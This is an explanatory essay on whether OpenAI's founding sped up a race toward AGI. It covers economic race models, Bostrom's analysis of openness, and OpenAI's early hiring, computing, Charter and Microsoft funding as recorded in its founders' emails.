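*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

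Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Skill matters more compared with taking risks when the maximum capability μ is large, because a team can then rarely overcome a difference in skill by skimping on safety.

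Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning beats watching an equally careful rival win by s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

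1 − μ/(en),

or zero once μ reaches en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 83% for six. A team on its own has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. The second team thus adds 50 percentage points, but the sixth adds only about three.

This largely explains why Hoffman and Christiano disagreed. Hoffman saw OpenAI as the second team and thought it did enormous damage, while Christiano saw it as one more team among several and thought it did little. They could have accepted the same model and still disagreed about n, the number of teams. However, a lone team is safe in this model only because Armstrong and colleagues gave it no reason to hurry and no way to fail except by skimping on safety. That is close to assuming that DeepMind alone would have been safe, so the model cannot be used to show it.

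When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team knows its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader takes too many precautions, the runner-up can win by taking fewer, and it benefits from doing so. The highest safety level at which the leader avoids this is s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. Hassabis's hope of using a lead to slow down near AGI follows the same logic, since a larger lead lets a team take more precautions. A newcomer that stays far behind the leader does no harm.

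The risk in this case is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is below e. Above that, one has to add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). In a third case each team knows only its own capability, and the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) beyond it. Armstrong and colleagues plot the results for two and five teams at an enmity of 0.5. At that enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

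| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and with five teams the winner is seldom weak. Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. At μ = 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's run a 50% risk of disaster if their enmity is 1, and none if it is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and, above all, encouraging groups to merge. OpenAI's founders instead started a new group two years later, and Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest that he felt considerable enmity toward it.

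Ignorance is the safest condition in every column of the table, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This result may not hold in a more realistic model. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to anything they learn later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, which rises steadily over time. If the danger is low enough, the firms race. If it is high, racing without pause is no longer an equilibrium, but the leader can stop and let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond.

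In the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms still race while their capabilities are below the threshold. Racing in 2015, when AI was too weak to cause a catastrophe, would do no harm in this model as long as the firms slowed down later. If they didn't, they would reach the dangerous stage after fewer years of safety work.

### More competitors with the same resources

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model when AI arrives. It also leaves out the incentives behind players' decisions to invest, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI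 first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

They then model what they call fragmentation, in which the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. Each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster, and doom becomes more likely if somebody builds AGI. This complicates the worked example. A newcomer that took all its people and money from the incumbent could still make AGI arrive sooner, because the same people would now spend less of their time on safety. The size of this effect depends on how much safety work there is to give up.

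The model also has a critical number of firms below which they expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

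Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100, and nobody building AGI is worth 0. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds it. A firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead can expect −20. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it faces the same expected loss from catastrophe but has a 40% chance of a success worth 10, so it expects −16. Joining is better than staying out, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about when to deploy. It argues that the catastrophe doesn't deter any player because it enters every player's payoff and cancels out when they compare their options.

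In this model, someone in Musk's position would not leave AGI to Google, as Christiano had suspected, but adding another competitor still makes things worse. Critics can therefore be right to wish a founder hadn't entered, even if entering was the right choice by his own standards.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the money on safety. Once there are more firms than the critical number, extra resources make doom more likely. So if OpenAI's backers brought in new money when there were few serious competitors, they might have both brought AGI forward and made it safer. Nobody knows whether the field was above or below the critical number in 2015, since the answer depends on how valuable and how dangerous one expects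 AGI to be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the opposite assumption about resources. Every laboratory has its own computing power, and a new laboratory does not reduce what the others have. The model covers only the takeoff, which Gan defines as the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories decide how much of their computing power to put into research. They share the danger of a catastrophe, but only one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win it.

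In Gan's model, each of N laboratories will accept another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a laboratory dislikes waiting, π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the prize. The term Nr arises because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds. The rest of the formula comes from the hope of beating N − 1 rivals. With Gan's figures, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. An industry under a common rule would wait for 0.25% a month, and so would a laboratory on its own, since the formula reduces to r when N is 1.

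A lone laboratory would then take 69 months over the takeoff, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Two would take 28 months with a 53% chance, three 18 months with 75%, and four less than 15 months with 81%. The first rival adds most of the risk, as in the example with Armstrong and colleagues' formula. But Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and chose κ to make three laboratories race at the scenario's speed. The pattern is therefore more informative than the percentages, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would reach the start of the takeoff.

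Economists do not agree that a third or fourth competitor makes things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everybody less reckless. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. The least restricted technology determines the risk for everyone, and the only downside of restrictions is that they make a player less competitive. If players care much less about winning than about surviving, the temptation to loosen restrictions is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.14 for six, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. A lone developer would be safer than any of these. In all the models, risk rises when a second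 developer joins the first, but the effect of further competitors differs from model to model.

### What publishing does to the leader

OpenAI was a new competitor that also planned to publish its research. Alexander had objected that publication lets careless developers keep up with careful ones. Soon after the launch, Bostrom (2016) examined this question at much greater length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. In the 2017 version in *Global Policy*, Bostrom thanks Christiano and all three founders of DeepMind, among others, for comments.

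He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas. In the short term this spreads existing techniques, which he thought would have a good but small effect because so much was already public. In the longer term, a laboratory that decides to be more open than its competitors plausibly speeds up research, especially if it works on theory. But he assumes that the money it gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption that doesn't affect AI, so this case again involves adding resources rather than moving them. He also mentions a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free research funded by philanthropists can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.

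Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help people working on capabilities. But he thought a little more openness would speed up progress only modestly, and he worried more that it would shrink the leader's margin. If all laboratories have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and the leader has less time before the others catch up.

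Suppose it takes six months to build and test a way of controlling an AI after the AI is working. A laboratory that is a year ahead can do this and still be first, but one that is three months ahead will probably be overtaken by a less careful rival. A careful laboratory will probably also be overtaken if the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If enough rivals are close behind, at least one of them is likely to go ahead without safeguards. Publication could therefore raise the risk considerably even if it left the arrival date almost unchanged.

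Bostrom accepts the founders' point that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, and quotes Musk on it. He is less convinced by Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. He points out that competition among humans did little to help the other hominids, and that different laboratories using the same published code may build AIs with the same flaw. Even if a balance among AIs did help, a single developer might be better at arranging one. He also worries that, in a world with many independent powers, some later technology may make attack much easier than defence.

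One of Bostrom's footnotes helps explain how a newcomer could catch up. Suppose that building AI takes k separate ideas and that a researcher hits on each at a rate r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has any given idea with probability p = 1 − exp(−ry), and a group of n has it with probability q = 1 − exp(−rny). The group is then (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as the individual to have all of them. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing. When five are missing, and the group and the individual don't share what they find, it is almost 13,000 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it seems right that secrecy gives big laboratories a huge advantage. OpenAI's hope of overtaking Google with a few dozen researchers therefore depended partly on Google continuing to publish.

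Gan, by contrast, concludes that full openness removes the reason to race. If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also moves all of them forward together, so each bears all the danger it adds, and they slow down to the pace that a common rule would set. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the competitors Bostrom describes share most of what they know but can still win with a last private step. Gan accepts that delayed releases and private research bring the race back, and that foreign rivals can read publications too.

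Bostrom's version fits OpenAI better, because Sutskever already expected the lab to share less as AGI got closer. Bostrom saw the appeal of starting open and closing later, since anything published early would probably have spread by the end anyway. But a lab that can close whenever it likes has not really made the commitment to sharing that might have calmed its rivals.

### Which assumptions fit 2015

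Armstrong and colleagues thought their no-information case resembled the state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. That was still true when OpenAI opened, as Sutskever's email about missing ideas suggests. The assumption of a prize for being first also fits what OpenAI's founders believed, whether or not they were right.

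The number of competitors is much harder to determine. OpenAI was roughly the second if we count only those that openly aimed at AGI and had serious money, and perhaps the sixth if we also count the other big corporate laboratories. The models' predictions are most pessimistic under the first count, which is also the one under which a newcomer's belief in AGI might spread to others.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits the few dozen leading researchers reasonably well, since nobody could quickly train more, but it fits money poorly, since OpenAI's backers promised a billion dollars that would not otherwise have gone to Google's AI teams. The mechanism that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe also requires firms to be doing safety work that they could abandon out of fear of a competitor. If hardly anyone at the big companies was working on the dangers of AGI in 2015, there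 was little safety work to cut, and the harm from this mechanism would have to come later.

The models assume that competitors are equals, and this assumption fits worst because OpenAI started far behind Google. A weak newcomer matters much less than an equal one, unless the leader expects it to catch up. The models are therefore more useful for thinking about what a successful OpenAI would do than about the laboratory that opened in December 2015.

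### Control, motives and shared safety work

The founders' fear of a single controller hardly appears in these models. In *Racing to the Precipice* it is part of enmity. Someone who believes that Hassabis would become a dictator has an enmity (e) close to 1, and the model treats this belief only as a reason to take risks, whether or not it is true. Armstrong and colleagues count no disaster if the wrong team wins and its AI works. During the debate over OpenAI's launch, Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrated power over AGI.

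Including that fear can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of ending in permanent rule by its owners, and that with two laboratories those chances are 20% and 10%. The expected harm is the same in both cases if permanent rule is half as bad as disaster, so anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer two laboratories. Alexander and Musk could therefore accept the same estimates of the risk and still disagree about OpenAI.

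Most of the models also treat all competitors as alike, whereas OpenAI's founders claimed to be better than the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can make private rivals more cautious, and that a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly can lead others to slow down. But OpenAI was not publicly controlled, and Altman planned to reach AGI first.

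Polborn's model is less encouraging, because the most reckless player alone determines how much restraint is possible. In Gan's model, when one laboratory almost stops its research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. With only two laboratories, the chance is slightly lower, at 53%, although Gan weights each laboratory's hazard differently in the two cases. Good intentions seem to help much more in a laboratory that would exist anyway than in one founded because of them.

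A newcomer can also do safety research that its competitors use. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out, since a team in their model can become safer only by giving up some of its chance of winning. A published method that is easy to adopt would improve that trade-off for everyone, including the most reckless. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it didn't reveal too much else. Gan's calculations suggest that competitors would lose part of the benefit by going faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their original speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, but this reduction doesn't require anyone to agree to slow down.

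## Competition for researchers and computers, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders often wrote to each other about hiring researchers and finding computers. Their messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include pay offers, chip counts and guesses about what Google had. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many researchers and how much computing power OpenAI added to the field in its first four years, and how much it only moved from other organizations.

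### The price of a researcher

On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill the new lab. He told Musk that DeepMind was already "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Sutskever committed within the hour, and the announcement went out that afternoon.

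OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch it added $100,000 to every salary and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman described this to Musk in February 2016, when he was making the next round of offers and wanted advice. He also listed what other companies were paying or offering:

| Who | Where | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus stock in Y Combinator's start-ups |
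| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (spoken offer) | about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current job) | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current job) | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Various people | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash |

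Nobody says in the later emails whether DeepMind made the counteroffers. OpenAI raised its salaries by more than half in a day just because it expected them, so the founding clearly caused some competition for staff. But researchers' pay was already high before OpenAI arrived. Facebook, Google and Apple were paying far more than OpenAI did at first, and DeepMind offered Schulman less than OpenAI ended up giving him.

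That soon changed for the most famous researchers. Brockman asked whether he should hold firm if Google tried to keep Goodfellow, and Musk told him to "go higher". OpenAI's tax filing showed that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Goodfellow more than $800,000 (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Goodfellow had worked there for only part of the year (MIT Technology Review, *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*). OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including over $7 million on salaries and benefits, so these two men received more than a third of the pay.

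Musk has said that he personally recruited Sutskever from Google. He testified in 2026 that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" afterwards. Musk was trying to convince the court that OpenAI owed its existence to him, so he had a reason to exaggerate his role. But Brockman's 2016 email also mentions the "numbers they threw at Ilya", which suggests that Google did try hard to keep him.

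### Mostly the same people

For the leading researchers, the founding of OpenAI mostly moved effort from one laboratory to another, as Ben Hoffman had guessed in 2017. Sutskever was already an AI researcher at Google when OpenAI hired him. Goodfellow also came from Google, and by January 2018 Brockman listed him as back there. Schulman and Zaremba had offers from DeepMind and Facebook, and would very probably have done similar work if OpenAI had never existed.

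OpenAI did add some new effort to the field. Musk told the staff on launch day to look for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, some of whom might otherwise have gone into other fields. High salaries can also draw students into a subject over several years, although an offer of $1.25 million from Facebook would have had that effect without OpenAI. The donors' money was also mostly new to the field, but the amount was small. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2017 to run AI at Musk's car company Tesla, estimated DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computing. If he was right, OpenAI's whole budget that year was less than a twentieth of DeepMind's.

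Moving a researcher can still speed up the field if the new employer lets more people use the results. Sutskever gave an example in an update to Musk in July 2017. DeepMind had just published videos of simulated figures that learned to run and jump over obstacles, and it wrote in its papers that it had used one of OpenAI's algorithms. The algorithm was an early version of proximal policy optimization, which trains a program by trial and error while limiting how much its behaviour can change at each step. So within two years of OpenAI's launch, its published work was helping DeepMind, which OpenAI was supposed to counterbalance.

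It is hard to say how much time this saved DeepMind. Schulman, who led the work on the algorithm, was the researcher DeepMind had offered $250,000. If he had accepted, DeepMind might well have had the method just as early, and other laboratories might have had to wait longer for it. OpenAI may therefore have spread the method more widely without producing it any sooner.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote that DeepMind's Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a group in which large technology companies and nonprofits discuss responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman was a competitor and gave no evidence for the claim. If it is even partly true, rivalry over reputation produced a forum for cooperation, an effect that models of racing usually leave out.

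### From 600 chips to 5,000

OpenAI could hire a few dozen good researchers on a nonprofit's budget, but getting enough computing power (compute) was harder. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI try out Microsoft's AI software and promote it to other developers. Musk said this made him "feel nauseous", and told Altman that OpenAI should not "evangelize" for anyone. Microsoft dropped the demand within four days. Microsoft's purpose, according to the original terms, was to speed up deep learning on its cloud service, Azure, and attract new developers. Deep learning, the method all the leading laboratories used, means training neural networks with many layers.

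In a memo of 12 June 2017, Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed so much more compute. He thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, rather than from running many experiments at once. Until recently, he argued, nobody had known how to spread a single experiment over many machines, so Google's wealth had only let it run more experiments than a university could. Now researchers could combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

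Suppose a laboratory wants every experiment to finish within ten days. If an experiment can use only one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which researchers train neural networks, then the largest possible experiment takes ten GPU-days of computing, however many chips the laboratory owns. If the chips can work together perfectly, a laboratory with 600 of them can run an experiment of 6,000 GPU-days, and one with 100,000 can run an experiment of a million GPU-days, so greater wealth lets a laboratory discover more.

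Sutskever made a similar argument in a second memo a month later. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they were trying to find out if an experiment takes longer, and choose a bigger model if it takes less time. The speed of the hardware, he argued, therefore limits what they can find. He compared this to particle physics, where cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small. He still thought, as he had in 2016, that several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

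OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook between 15,000 and 20,000. He thought that DeepMind gave each researcher about 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain to build AlphaGo. He had also heard that Google Brain's researchers used up DeepMind's quotas when they ran their own experiments. If so, even DeepMind, the supposed leader of the field, could not get all the compute it wanted from its parent company. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a single project had vast resources and time to spare.

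Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year, and he expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps by gaining exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up with which OpenAI was discussing a merger. This conflicted with the founders' original hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check.

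The memo was partly a request for money, and its predictions were far too confident. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". His figures for Google were a competitor's guesses. But OpenAI's own experiments supported the memo's main point. It was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores just for a simplified one-on-one version, and Sutskever expected the full game to require experiments at least ten times larger.

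On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat a professional player at a simplified version of Dota, live at the game's world championship. Musk wrote to his co-founders that evening that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called this "the triggering event". Within weeks they were quarrelling over who would control a for-profit company. China's government had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Musk saw this as perhaps another reason to change course, because he thought the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit to government project.

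### Karpathy's warning

In January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk charts of the papers that different institutions had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, and the four strongest universities between 20 and 30 each. Less than an hour later Musk sent his co-founders the email in which he said OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure". He thought that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

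Brockman replied that counting papers was misleading because OpenAI did not encourage people to write them. He counted only two major demonstrations of working AI systems in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. The comparison was generous to OpenAI, since AlphaZero had mastered chess, Go and shogi, while OpenAI's program had mastered a simplified version of one video game. He admitted that OpenAI was losing people over pay, which he thought was almost the only reason they left.

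Musk also asked Karpathy what he thought OpenAI should do. Karpathy guessed that DeepMind was costing about half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made a profit of around $20 billion in 2016 and could pay for DeepMind even if it never earned anything. Karpathy strongly suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. The core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, and most progress had come from more compute, more data and better infrastructure.

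Karpathy then argued that when a small laboratory publishes a new algorithm, any competitor can copy it almost at once, but only one with enormous computers can get the full benefit. The large laboratory gets a powerful system from research the small one paid for. He concluded that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google "for free".

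Alexander and Bostrom had worried that openness would help others catch up with the leader, whereas Karpathy feared that it would help the leader stay in front. Publication reduces a laboratory's lead if that lead depends on secret ideas, but a laboratory that leads because of its computers gains more ideas to run on them. Sutskever's memos suggest that Google's lead in 2018 increasingly came from its computers.

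If Karpathy was right, OpenAI was bringing AGI closer without restraining the company it was founded to restrain. DeepMind's use of OpenAI's algorithm was an example of what he described. But he wrote "might", and there are reasons to think the effect was modest. If algorithms had mattered little since the 1990s, a few more would not have helped Google much. Google also published far more papers than OpenAI, so OpenAI was probably getting more research for free than it was giving.

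Karpathy's argument left OpenAI with a choice between closing its research, giving up the competition and finding money on Google's scale. He recommended finding the money, but doubted that OpenAI could do so by building its own product, which would take a long time and distract from research. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, where he worked, and pay for research from sales of self-driving cars. Musk, who ran Tesla, forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right", though he thought that even with Tesla, OpenAI had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google.

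*OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports OpenAI's account that Musk tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla and failed. He left the board in February 2018. On 17 December that year, Altman wrote to him that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI had been running at least some of its experiments on Google's computers. Nine days later Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability that OpenAI would be relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He thought even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately.

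Musk was not a neutral judge, because he had lost the struggle for control of OpenAI. But the chip counts and budgets support his view that it was very weak in 2018, so fear of OpenAI probably did little to speed up Google's research at the time. Google's managers may have been more worried than Musk supposed, since he could not see their emails. Even so, OpenAI was renting computers from Google, which gave them little reason for alarm.

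### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that addressed the danger of a race. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

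In theory such a promise could help a lot, because a leader that expects its closest rival to join it can use its lead to work on safety without fear that the rival will overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended encouraging rival groups to merge, and OpenAI was offering in advance to do so. In a draft of its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI also said, unusually for a company, that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

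However, OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company to decide whether a rival deserved its help. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2018, but seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They could easily have decided that DeepMind was not value-aligned. OpenAI would also have needed to know how close a rival was to AGI, which a secretive rival could hide. The Charter also has no provision for two or three projects getting close at the same time, when helping one would not end the race.

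The promise also applied only near the end of the race. The Charter states that to be effective, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. OpenAI therefore intended to compete for years and then stop at the right moment, much as firms do in the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the closer OpenAI came to AGI, the more its staff and investors would have to give up to keep the promise.

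OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, with the promise unchanged. But the five principles Altman (2026) set out that April in *Our principles* did not include it. He wrote only that OpenAI expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted the omission and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's intentions, although Altman did not say he was withdrawing the promise. It is odd that he didn't mention it, because he wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed.

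His later statements are consistent with this. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, which he called the "Demis plan", the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through a single international consortium. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), he also told them that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. In November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, "competition drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. So the promise of 2018 still existed on paper in the middle of 2026, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

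### Selling shares to buy compute

OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving it. As a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI figures cited by Metz and Ghaffary. This was far short of the $1 billion it had announced. In January 2018 its leaders considered an initial coin offering, in which a company sells a new digital currency to the public. Some of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

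By March Altman was working on a different plan. Four or five large companies would invest in OpenAI, and each could earn back at most 50 times what it put in. Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed, wrote that the companies seemed willing to do this "just for access reasons". They apparently cared more about being close to the technology than about the profits, much as Google had when it bought DeepMind.

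The company that OpenAI created in March 2019 followed this design and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Reid Hoffman and the investment firm Khosla Ventures led the first round. In the draft announcement, OpenAI said that the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field" had forced it to expand much faster than planned. It expected to need many billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit.

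OpenAI was partly following a trend. Sutskever noted in 2017 that Google had used a hundred times the usual amount of compute in one project, and that Facebook had trained a single model on 256 GPUs. Spending would have risen without OpenAI, but its leaders chose to match that spending to keep up with Google. This choice is the clearest link between the founding and an increase in resources. It also meant that OpenAI had to find investors, which a nonprofit content to study safety with a few hundred chips would not have needed to do.

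In the same month, Altman told Musk that he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive provider of cloud computing. Karpathy had expected a partnership with a large company such as Apple or Amazon to fail because the companies were too different, and Musk had thought OpenAI had no chance without a dramatic increase in resources. Microsoft now provided that increase, though not yet the billions per year that Musk had thought necessary.

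Without OpenAI, Microsoft might still have put some of this money into AI. It had its own large research arm and had been trying to bring deep learning to Azure since at least 2016. It could have spent the $1 billion on its own researchers or on ordinary cloud services. It is much less likely to have given so much to one small team that openly aimed at AGI and believed the way to get there was to run the largest experiments it could. The investment was about seven times everything OpenAI had raised in donations, and more than fifty times what Sutskever had asked for in 2017 to buy and run 5,000 GPUs for a year. Until then, OpenAI had mainly drawn researchers away from other employers and published their findings. From 2019 it could also add a substantial amount of compute to the field.

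## Language models and scaling, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI spent much of the computing power it got from Microsoft on language models, which are programs that predict text. These models provide the best technical argument that OpenAI brought AGI closer. In 2020 OpenAI built a model ten times as large as any comparable one, found that the extra size made it far more capable, and published the result. Google and DeepMind then built similar models. How much OpenAI sped up the field depends on when they would have done so without its example, which could have been many years later or only a few months later.

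### Predicting the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a computer slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. To write something, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

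Predicting text well requires many other skills. A program continuing "The capital of Mongolia is" does better if it has learned some geography, and one completing a sum does better if it can add.

Researchers measure the quality of the predictions by the "loss", which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a lot of text. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6.

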